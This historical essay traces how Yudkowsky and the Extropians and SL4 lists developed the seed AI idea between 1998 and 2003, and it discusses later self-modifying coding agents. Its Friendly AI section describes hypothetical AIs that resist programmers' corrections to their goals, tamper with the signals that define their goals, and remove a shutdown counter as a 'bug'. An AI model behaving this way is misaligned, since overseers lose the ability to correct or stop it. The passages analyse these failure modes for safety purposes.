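# Seed AI and recursive self-improvement on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, 1998 to 2003

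## The people, mailing lists and documents, 1998 to 2003

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer without an academic post, worked out the idea between 1998 and 2003, mostly on two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, and at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2000. He planned to write a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and rewrite itself until it was more intelligent than one. Subscribers to the lists disagreed about whether this could work, and about whether going from human-level intelligence to far beyond it would take hours or decades.

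### Good and Vinge

The idea that intelligent machines might build better ones predates the mailing lists. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument does not depend on the date. It also does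 not establish how fast machines would improve. A machine that can design a better one might take a long time to produce one that is only slightly better, and Good's definition does not rule that out.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, dates his first printed piece on the subject to January 1983 in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He gave a fuller account ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge quoted Good and argued that progress will speed up once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that this progress will include creating still more intelligent beings in still less time. He supported this with an analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can try out a "what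 if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such trials much faster still would bring a change as large as the one from animals to humans. Vinge called the event a singularity because the models that people use to think about the future would fail there.

Good wrote only about machines, but Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He based his dates on the steady growth of computing power, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that if nobody could automate the complex design work behind each new generation of hardware, computing power would level off and runaway growth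 in intelligence would never start.

Vinge also called a human-level mind that merely runs faster only "weakly" superhuman. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would ever produce a human insight. A larger change would have to come from rebuilding the mind, which is what a seed AI is supposed to do to itself.

### The Extropians list and the debate of September 1998

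The Extropy Institute, whose leading figure was the philosopher Max More, launched the Extropians list in the 1990s. The word "extropy" was coined to mean the opposite of entropy. A reporter for The Observer (1995) who met some of the group in a Californian apartment described computer programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who wanted to get past the limits of biology. The Wikipedia entry reproduced in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* includes among the better-known subscribers the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the programmer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Many of these people knew a great deal, but they had all chosen to join a list about the far future, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

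In September 1998 Hanson used the Extropians list for an organised debate. Hanson (1998) wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they seldom stayed on one topic long enough to examine it, so he asked everyone to discuss Vinge's version. The 34 invitees, counting Hanson himself, included Good, Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian and many Extropians regulars. Thirteen wrote comments and Vinge replied to them. Then, from 6 to 20 September, anyone could join an open discussion on the list. The comments were short; Yudkowsky's had a limit of 1,500 words, as he mentions in *Singularity Analysis*, a long page he wrote afterwards.

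Some of the open discussion was about Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee what superhuman minds would do. Finney (1998) used the common comparison of humans to insects to argue against this claim. A butterfly understands nothing of human thought, yet it avoids people quite successfully, so humans might likewise predict what matters to them about their successors. Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, thought that much of the singularity had already happened, since firms and markets produce things, such as a Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands. Hanson and More disputed Vinge's timing.

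In his answer, which Hanson posted for him on 16 September, Vinge reduced the position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years, and the second was that once it exists, progress will take forms that are harder to understand than any in the past. He treated the rest as speculation, and for planning purposes he sorted the possible futures into no singularity (or none that anybody recognises), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman intelligence within hours to months, while a soft takeoff takes years, decades or longer. Vinge gave no durations for either term in that message. He wrote that AI carried a "high possibility of a hard takeoff", while intelligence amplification, the improvement of people by means of computers, might develop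 slowly and then turn explosive.

He then ranked his scenarios, from most to least probable:

1. a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", meaning that the intelligence arises across a great many small connected systems;
2. no singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering as they know it and fail to manage complexity;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the picture of people and their machines as one large organism, which he expected to bring a very gentle takeoff.

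Vinge's list does not explicitly include a single program that rewrites itself. Its second entry, a failure of software, would also stop a seed AI. Vinge gave an order but no probabilities, and he called betting on it "really foolish now", so the ranking records only one well-placed person's hunches at the time.

Hanson gave up the same morning. He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes will come with superhuman beings, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept and had not been defended. The complaint was fair about speed, because Vinge sorts the possible outcomes into three categories but gives almost no reason in the message to expect one over another.

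### The term "seed AI"

Yudkowsky did have reasons, and he had brought them into the debate on its second day, 7 September 1998. In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a web document of that name, 210 kilobytes long and about half finished. One of its joking alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs". He was four days short of nineteen, according to the birth date in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He had released a temporary version early so that people could use it in Hanson's debate. He credited More with provoking the work by challenging the assertion that an AI of human ability would lead to a superhuman one. Yudkowsky had tried to write down every principle that would affect the path of such an AI, and at about three in the morning he realized that the answer needed its own page.

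On 24 November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: AI* that he had invented the term "seed AI". He was answering another subscriber, Rob Harris, who had complained about talk of seed AI turning into a "self aware nemesis of humanity". Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses its new intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on. The process ends when the AI reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology. The announcement of September 1998 already contains the phrase, which is consistent with his claim, but someone else may have used it earlier.

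More than thirty years earlier, Good had proposed the concept of a machine that designs better machines. His argument begins with a machine that already surpasses every human at everything, including machine design. Yudkowsky added a starting point and a method. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) describes a seed AI as "initially dumber than human", so it has to reach the human level partly by its own efforts, a stage Good's reasoning does not cover. Anyone who defends seed AI must therefore explain how a program that is worse than its programmers at nearly everything could still improve itself usefully, and the design documents are largely an attempt to do so.

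### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted fewer debates and more work. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that the Extropians list kept up a "continuous sheen of futurism", but that people complained that it neglected what to do now, that nobody on it had the resources to do anything, and that too many of the posts were poor. He responded with a restricted list for people who wanted to bring the singularity about, and he approved every subscriber personally. Its charter confined philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future is desirable to the Extropians list. This seems odd now, because the goals of a seed AI soon became his main subject.

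SL4 followed, with its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky had devised for ideas about the future. According to Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, readers have found their level when "lower levels seem boring while higher ones look flaky". In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that people were using the levels for whatever fascinated them, when he had intended the scale to measure what a person could accept calmly. An SL4 reader was thus someone who no longer found superhuman intelligence shocking and could discuss the details.

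The traffic was mixed. In March 2000 a subscriber shared a Washington Post article on the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned that new technologies might cause something like human extinction. Greg A (2000), the head of a small technology firm, replied by recommending the technology his company was developing. Two years later, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky was still describing SL4 as a list for advanced topics, where people preferred not to rehash the basics. SL4 never attracted a separate audience. Around 2004 its chat room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's, and there was "considerable overlap" between the people in the two rooms, according to SL4's chat page.

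One former subscriber, writing more than twenty years later in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, remembers artificial general intelligence as the big topic on SL4, above all whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. In November 1999, however, he had told the Extropians that he was certainly not worrying about a seed AI becoming a nemesis of humanity. Timelines dates his change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. A text from early in the period can therefore contradict a later one on this point.

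The same impatience led to the institute. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians in September 1999 how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had found their founders, funders and volunteers. On 1 January 2000 he published version 1.0 of *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed a nonprofit, an open-source AI project and an industry around it, with a seed AI finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He set these dates as deadlines because he expected nanotechnology to make a war of extinction possible and wanted the AI to exist first. He stated that 2010 was not the most likely date.

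On 18 May 2000 Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, 180 kilobytes long, in time for a Foresight gathering. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," wrote Yudkowsky (2000) in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, though he added that this was only the beginning. According to its own web page, as quoted in Timelines, the Singularity Institute was incorporated on 27 July 2000, and its founders were Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky. On its tax form they gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky was blunter in an April 2001 notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, where he wrote that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building and teaching the seed AI that becomes the first AI beyond human level. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research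 Institute in 2013.

By then Yudkowsky had dropped much of the earlier plan. In a note added to it, he wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might let a private research team do the job with fewer resources, in three stages and without an industry around it. He cited version 2 of his own design document as the reason for this confidence.

Three longer texts followed. *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, the successor to version 2, came out in 2001. Version 1.0 of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, the first long treatment of the goals of such a machine, is dated 15 June 2001. It opens with praise from Drexler and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who both belonged to the same circle. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He also co-edited the book for which Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a theory of how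 a mind's parts fit together. A draft went to SL4 on 7 April 2002 and to the Extropians two weeks later, when Yudkowsky (2002), in *PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, still described the book as forthcoming. The book was published in 2007.

The programming went less well than the writing. In July 2001 the institute announced that it had begun work on Flare, a programming language meant to help build the AI, but it cancelled the project in 2003. In April 2003, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute still needed an executive director and some "extremely bright programmers".

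## The design argument for a self-improving AI

In *Coding a Transhuman AI*, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky tried to explain how a program less intelligent than its programmers could improve itself. His basic answer was that a program can be stupid in general and still be good at programming. Since the program is made of code, it can use this skill to improve its other abilities, some of which will help it program.

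### A sense for code

The first text described a mind built from domain modules, or "domdules", each covering one field. Yudkowsky summarised their four functions in *The Plan to Singularity*. A module represents the basic elements of its field in data structures and notices simple facts about them, such as similarities and causal links. It understands a design by connecting these facts with a purpose. It invents by starting from a goal and creating a design that meets it. When Rob Harris asked in November 1999 how a program could "understand" its source code, Yudkowsky referred him to this scheme.

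The most important module would deal with source code. Yudkowsky compared it to the visual cortex, which processes sight. People have no equivalent brain region for code, so a human programmer works like a blind painter filling in a picture pixel by pixel. In June 1999 another subscriber asked whether the AI would grow up in a simple simulated space or face full vision and language from the start. Yudkowsky replied that it needed no artificial environment, because AIs were already native to code. This is a reason to think that machines might overtake people at programming before most other skills. But the visual cortex is only an analogy, and somebody would still have to work out what the equivalent for code contains.

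Yudkowsky's one precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own heuristics, the rules of thumb by which it searched for ideas. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and credited it with promising results in fields from games to chip design. Yudkowsky (2002) was more careful two years later, writing in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that Eurisko's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, and that later AI projects had reused almost none of its design.

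### How improvements feed back

The 2002 paper is mostly about general intelligence and turns to seed AI only in its third and last part. Yudkowsky blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind intelligence. He thought of a mind as a "supersystem" of many specialised parts that depend on one another, and he described it at five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Programmers would build crude versions of all the parts at once to get a complete but very weak mind. Whatever intelligence it had could then help to develop the parts.

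Evolution could not work this way, because it has no foresight and cannot make several changes that are useful only together. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving a spare word a new meaning would allow new proteins, but it would also wreck nearly everything else in the organism unless millions of other changes happened at once. Human programmers routinely make coordinated changes, and an AI might learn to do the same.

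The feedback has three steps:

1. Computational subsystems, the basic machinery of the mind, give rise to cognitive talents.
2. Talents combine with acquired expertise to give competence in a particular domain, such as programming.
3. Competence in programming "wraps around" and improves the subsystems.

If the AI rewrites the routine that finds its memories, for instance, it recalls useful programming tricks more often, programs slightly better, and may spot a way to improve another routine. Any learning program can add to its expertise, but improving its talents takes more intelligence, and improving its subsystems takes still more.

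Yudkowsky called the start of this process self-encapsulation. Once the AI has improved one of its components, it is partly the cause of that component. Any later improvement to the AI, even one the programmers make, therefore improves the component's cause, and the AI may be able to improve the component again. He expected these secondary gains to be small compared with the programmers' own work if the AI had taken over only a few small components.

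Yudkowsky also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an unchanging outside process improves a stock of content. In human culture, for example, knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, so it grows exponentially, but the brains acquiring it have stayed essentially the same. Evolution acting on the genes of early humans is another example. In strong self-improvement, the improvements also make the improving process more intelligent. He knew of no natural process that works like this.

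Yudkowsky concluded from the distinction that the growth of human culture shows neither that a seed AI would improve at least exponentially in its early stages nor that it would improve at most exponentially later on. This is consistent, but if strong self-improvement has no precedent, he cannot use the record of past growth to support a forecast of sudden change, just as critics cannot use it to refute one.

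### The optimizing compiler and the ladder

An optimizing compiler translates source code into machine code and makes the result run faster. It can compile its own source code to produce a faster compiler, but the new compiler applies the same optimizations as the old one, so another pass brings no further improvement. Yudkowsky used optimizing compilers as his example of improvement that stops, because a fixed set of routines uses up every opportunity it can detect while the program's design stays the same. He had held a similar view when he wrote the *Plan*, which included a "self-optimizing compiler" as a step towards seed AI. He expected that compiler to yield a superbly optimized design but doubted that it would yield a new one.

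To say where between a compiler and a full seed AI a program stands, the 2002 paper divides development into "epochs". One series concerns who does the improving:

1. The AI can do no more than an optimizing compiler.
2. It understands and improves a handful of its components, but this does not noticeably speed up the project.
3. It does a significant share of the work, while overall progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity.
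4. It makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as the programmers do, but they are better at it or have more time.

A second series of stages describes how far the improvements lead. After the compiler stage, the AI is like a classical search program, which can find extra improvements with more computing power but needs exponentially more for each step. In the next stage, the AI can always find many small improvements, but only the programmers can make it intelligent enough to find new kinds. In the last stage, the AI's own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to do so.

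Yudkowsky left the obvious next stages off his lists, remarking that AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo, but discussed them anyway. Beyond some point the AI would no longer need programmers. Whether it gets there depends on what he called the ladder question, which is whether climbing one rung reveals enough improvements to reach the next. He also compared improvements to dominoes, where the important number is how many others each one knocks over. If every improvement leads to further improvements worth half as much, the total is only twice the first one, but if they are worth at least as much, the process has no built-in end. Yudkowsky did not estimate this ratio, and the design does not specify it.

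A third series deals with how well the AI understands programs, an area where AI has clearly advanced since 2002. In the second of its four epochs, the AI can change an algorithm in line with simple beliefs about the code's purpose. For example, it would understand what a stack built on a linked list has in common with one built on an array. Yudkowsky thought this was beyond the AI of his day, at least if the AI had to work it out for itself. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled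 computing environment. Even with those limits, a system that can do this is far more capable than an optimizing compiler. But Claude was working on other people's software, so the result shows programming skill and leaves the ladder question open.

### The claimed advantages of machine minds

Yudkowsky expected an AI to need less than human intelligence before it became useful to itself, because machines have advantages that people lack. These are the main ones:

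- **Serial speed.** Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of 2002 could execute billions of steps one after another in the same time. That is a factor of at least five million.
- **More hardware.** Between Australopithecus and modern humans, over about five million years, prefrontal capacity grew sixfold relative to other primates. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows as much in 3.9 years.
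- **Access to itself.** People can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons. An AI could inspect and change itself down to the code.
- **Direct sharing.** AIs could exchange memories and skills without putting them into words, or a project could run one large mind in place of many small ones. Six humans have a fair advantage over one human, he noted, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.
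- **Steadiness.** A program does not get bored or distracted, and it can apply great effort to small, tedious improvements that people neglect.

A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses working in parallel, and Yudkowsky estimated that a human might have millions or hundreds of millions of times the processing power of a 2002 personal computer. An ordinary computer would therefore have to use its whole advantage in serial speed to imitate the brain's parallelism, and might still fall short. So he claimed that an AI would think faster than a human mainly in simple, routine reasoning, and with its full intelligence only if it had enough hardware or sufficiently optimized code.

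The figure of 3.9 years is arithmetically correct, since a sixfold increase takes about 2.6 doublings. But it is based on amounts of hardware, and Yudkowsky granted that intelligence is more a matter of software. More hardware helps once somebody has a design that can use it. At the same rate of doubling, computing power would have grown about ten-thousandfold in the twenty years before he wrote, and nobody had built a general intelligence with it.

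### How much follows from the argument

Yudkowsky's strongest argument in the paper is against the idea that AI would reach human level and stay there. Humans are the first species on Earth able to study intelligence, so we should expect them to be at the level where that first becomes possible, and this gives no reason to think the level is a limit. Programmers working with transistors also face different constraints from evolution working with neurons. For an AI to stop at human level, every route to further improvement would have to close at exactly that point, which Yudkowsky thought too great a coincidence. He concluded that AI could remain well below human level or well above it, but that there was no reason to expect a long period in between.

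This argument is convincing against a permanent ceiling at human level. It is weaker as a case that an AI would pass through the human range quickly, because if progress is slow at every level, it will be slow there too, without any coincidence. There is even reason to expect some slowing there, since the programmers can no longer supply the ideas the AI lacks once it passes human level.

His other argument is that if people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can learn the programming they used to build it. That seems right in principle. But a whole team may have spent years on the work, so an AI equal to one of its members could need a long time to add much. The time needed would depend on the AI's advantages in speed and hardware, and on how many copies the project could afford to run.

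Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins, or how fast progress would be after that. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". It works only once the programmers have built something with real intelligence, and without that the program never becomes more than an optimizing compiler. The design argument therefore assumes that the hardest part of the problem can be solved.

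### Forecasts, Flare and the milestones

Yudkowsky had been far more confident in a message of 18 September 1998, which Hanson included in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). He wrote that he believed the singularity would happen because "I, personally, think I can do it." With computing power equal to a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he said, he could have an AI of transhuman technological and scientific ability within five years, and the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With substantially less computing power, he said, building the AI might take ten years.

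That November another subscriber, Eugene Leitl, asked for a schedule and an explanation of the cost, which was about a billion dollars at the low end. Yudkowsky offered no schedule and called the cost a "Pure Intuitive figure", a guess at the number of programmers and the time needed to implement everything in *Coding a Transhuman AI*. When he later decided that a private team might do the job without a whole industry, he still had no working program to check the estimate against.

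When O'Regan asked in June 1999 whether he had started building, Yudkowsky answered that he was first designing a programming language, which became Flare. Flare would represent programs, data and the state of a running program in XML, a general format for labelled data, so that one program could easily attach notes to the parts of another. He expected this to make code easier for an AI to examine. In the *Plan*, he admitted to "aggravated vaporware" and said he had half a megabyte of notes but no finished design.

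After the institute began work on Flare, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Milestones for GISAI* that Flare was a tool and that the milestones for seed AI had nothing to do with it. The first steps in the GISAI (*General Intelligence and Seed AI*) design were modest. The parts had to work separately, and then produce one "choreographed" thought, which the programmers had planned in advance but which ran on general machinery. The programmers would then write by hand a symbol for "three billiard balls", add others such as "four", and work up to "number". Next they would delete the symbol for "three" and see whether the AI could form it again. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe after several of these steps, but he expected that forming the concept of number unaided would be extremely difficult.

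Three stages would lead from there to the singularity. In the first, the AI modifies itself without intelligence while the programmers try to reach general intelligence. In the second, it uses that intelligence to understand its own design and rewrites itself in machine code. In the third, its skills rise to human level, or it gets more hardware, until it passes that level. In the same message he defined a hard takeoff as one in which the AI climbs without significant further human help and does not stop until it is well past human intelligence. The definition included no timescale. He thought a hard takeoff would probably begin before the AI equalled a human. He acknowledged that he knew of many things that should be sufficient for one, but not which of them were necessary.

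In a February 2002 reply to another subscriber, Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, self-improvement 10%, and Friendliness, the design of benevolent and stable goals, the last 10%. This division fits the 2002 paper well. Most of the work would go into a problem that AI researchers had failed to solve in fifty years, and only a small part into the feature that gave seed AI its name.

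The institute never finished a seed AI. At the end of the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he intended to try building a mind as soon as the institute found the money, but the next year it cancelled Flare. The edit history of the *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky later founded, includes a note that the text needs updating because it still describes the institute as trying to build one. The project ended too early to test whether the parts would work together or whether a working whole would improve itself.

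### A program that rewrites its own code

Researchers have since built programs that do part of what Yudkowsky described. For *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Most changes can't be proven beneficial in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each new version on programming tasks instead.

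In each round their system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had begun making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

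Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with only weak self-improvement, in which the original agent made all the changes and the improver stayed constant. Its gains came early and then tapered off quickly. Progress went further when the improved agents made the next changes, as in strong self-improvement. This is experimental evidence for the feedback Yudkowsky had argued for, at least over 80 rounds and on one kind of task.

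The system could not change the language model that supplied most of the agent's intelligence, how it maintained the archive, or how it chose which agent to modify next. In the terms of 2002, it had encapsulated its tools and working methods but not its deepest subsystems. When the researchers replaced the model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's score rose to 59.5%, a gain that came from human developers rather than from the system itself. A single run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer one would keep improving. Some later systems have removed one of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

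## Creating Friendly AI and goals that must survive self-modification

A program that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite the part that sets its goals. It might do this by accident, or because another goal is easier to reach. It might instead defend a goal that its programmers got wrong. A seed AI's designers therefore have to choose its goals and make sure they stay sound through changes nobody has foreseen. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are benevolent toward people and stay that way as it changes itself.

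### From no worry to a contingency plan

In November 1999 Yudkowsky was not worried that a seed AI would turn on humanity. On 6 November 2000, he told the Extropians that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about the issue, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. If there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover and obey, programmers do not need to teach a superintelligence morality.

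*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how Yudkowsky came to doubt this. In 2000 he thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right at all. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, was probably one of them. Such people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish, so he began devising a fallback morality that programmers could put into the machine. According to a companion essay, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, in 2001 he still considered Friendly AI a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He wrote both essays years later to teach a lesson about admitting mistakes, but the message of November 2000 confirms the main point.

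### Planning for the worst case

The contingency plan grew to the length of a book. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, began with the assumptions a careful designer should make. He compared the problem to building a toll bridge. A conservative forecast of revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Caution about AI likewise means different things to a forecaster and a designer:

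| Question | Cautious forecast | Cautious design assumption |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is the takeoff? | Months or years to pass human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| Do people take part? | The AI needs their help to improve | The AI redesigns itself without them |
| How powerful is the AI? | It must cooperate with people to survive | It has its own nanotechnology and need not bargain |
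| Can people fix an error? | Someone can always pull the plug | The first version must contain no irrecoverable error |

Yudkowsky added that the designer should expect the programmers to make fundamental philosophical errors. These assumptions rule out any safeguard that works only while the AI is weak, ignorant or under guard. If the stakes are high enough, planning for a hard takeoff is sensible even for someone who thinks it unlikely. He thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, but the bridge analogy does not support that forecast.

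Yudkowsky divided the work of creating a Friendly AI into three problems. *Content* is getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, *acquisition* is getting it to learn what is Friendly, and *structure* is getting it to want to learn. He thought acquisition was probably the hardest, but that anyone able to build a dangerously intelligent AI would already have solved most of it. Structure was the problem unique to Friendly AI, and it mattered most because an AI that wants to learn can correct its programmers' mistakes about content.

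### Goals as hypotheses

*Creating Friendly AI* describes a goal system with supergoals, which the AI values for themselves, and subgoals, which it values only because it expects them to lead to a supergoal. For example, a person gets into the car to drive to work, and drives to work to make money. If the office closes, the person no longer has a reason to get into the car. Similarly, the AI revises its subgoals as it learns about the world. Even self-improvement is a subgoal for a Friendly seed AI, which pursues it because it expects a better version of itself to serve Friendliness better.

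Supergoals do not correct themselves in this way. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete one. If it lets them, its future self will work for only two, which is a worse future by its present standards. So it will resist, however good the programmers' reasons are. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer and refuses to change its goal, because a change would mean fewer copies. In a second version, the AI's highest goal is for the programmer to be satisfied with its goal system, so it proposes to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction.

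Yudkowsky's solution was *external reference semantics*. The AI treats its supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself, what Friendliness really is. It treats the programmers' statements as evidence about Friendliness, rather than treating those statements or the programmers' approval as the goal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI gives a probability of 90% to goal A being the right one and 10% to goal B. The programmers then make a correction that is 20 times more likely if they meant B than if they meant A. This raises the odds on B from 1 to 9 to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. The AI now has good reason to favour B, and also to ask another question before doing anything drastic. An AI with A fixed as its goal might understand that its programmers had meant B and still pursue A, because their intentions were never part of its goal.

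In the book's calculation, the AI trusts the programmers far more. It starts out 90% sure that an action is Friendly and assumes that the programmers would wrongly condemn only one Friendly action in 10,000. If they object, the probability that the action is unFriendly jumps from 10% to 99.9%. If they say nothing, the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly rises to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones.

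Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep consulting its programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks them and a 50% chance if it does not. Asking therefore serves its goals, whichever answer turns out to be right.

The scheme depends on how reliable the AI believes its programmers are, and that belief initially comes from what they told it. Yudkowsky admitted that this circularity was "both irreducible and real", but did not think it was fatal. He also warned that calling a number a probability does not make it one. If the numbers simply change whenever a programmer types something, the AI's real goal becomes the typing, and it may look for ways to produce the right keystrokes itself.

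### Correcting the source of the goals

External reference semantics can correct wrong goals but not a badly designed goal system. It also becomes less effective as the AI becomes more intelligent. Beyond what Yudkowsky called the Bayesian Boundary, the AI can predict everything the programmers would say, so hearing them say it gives it almost no new information.

He therefore added *causal validity semantics*, under which the AI examines the process that gave it its goals and may judge that process faulty. His example is someone who sets out to type "friendly" and gets "frqendly". The "q" wasn't part of the plan, so the normal response is to delete it. An AI would treat a goal the same way if it came from a programming bug, stray radiation or a programmer's delusion. It would try to become the AI that its makers would have built without the error. If its makers came to regret giving it causal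 validity semantics, it should ideally be able to agree and replace those too.

It is difficult for the AI to judge its origins because the standards it uses have the same origins. Yudkowsky relied on a rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause, and he saw that the rule undermines itself. There were no valid causes before life on Earth, so at some point a valid effect must have come from an invalid cause. He wrote that he was "still slightly shaky on this part". His answer was that the AI would check its principles against one another, and that an arbitrary goal slipped in among them would stand out. This might catch an isolated error, but principles that are wrong in a consistent way could pass the check, and *Creating Friendly AI* offers no outside test for them.

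Yudkowsky wanted the AI's goals to end up independent of its particular programmers. He divided a human mind into a panhuman layer that nearly everyone shares, a "gaussian" layer of abilities that vary along a bell curve, and a personal layer of beliefs and memories. The AI would base its morality on the first two layers, combined across humanity. He expected selfish wishes largely to cancel out, since each person favours someone different, while altruistic wishes would add up. Until then, the AI would follow a simpler rule: avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, and try to fulfil people's requests. He concluded that such an AI could handle any moral problem a human could, but called this conclusion "very tentative".

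### Controlled ascent

An AI becomes capable of a hard takeoff when it has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting code. Neither depends on how much its programmers have taught it about Friendliness, so it could reach that point before its goals are ready. Yudkowsky proposed a *controlled ascent*, in which the AI pauses while the programmers catch up on teaching it Friendliness.

*Creating Friendly AI* suggests that a primitive system count its own improvements. If it normally makes 1,000 a day, it stops improving itself once 50,000 have built up without a programmer checking it. At 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down, and if that fails, a separate piece of code forces a shutdown at 51,050. The system checks the count after every improvement, since a lot could happen in an hour. The counter is easy to add and could work on any self-improving program, but it measures the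 number of improvements and not their size, so a few very large ones would not trigger it.

A more intelligent AI might also find the counter and remove it as a bug. So the AI needs its own reason to stop, which is that growth without outside guidance might make its future self unFriendly. External reference semantics can supply this reason, because an AI that may be wrong about its goals can benefit from a check. Yudkowsky thought the pause could only be temporary, and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during it.

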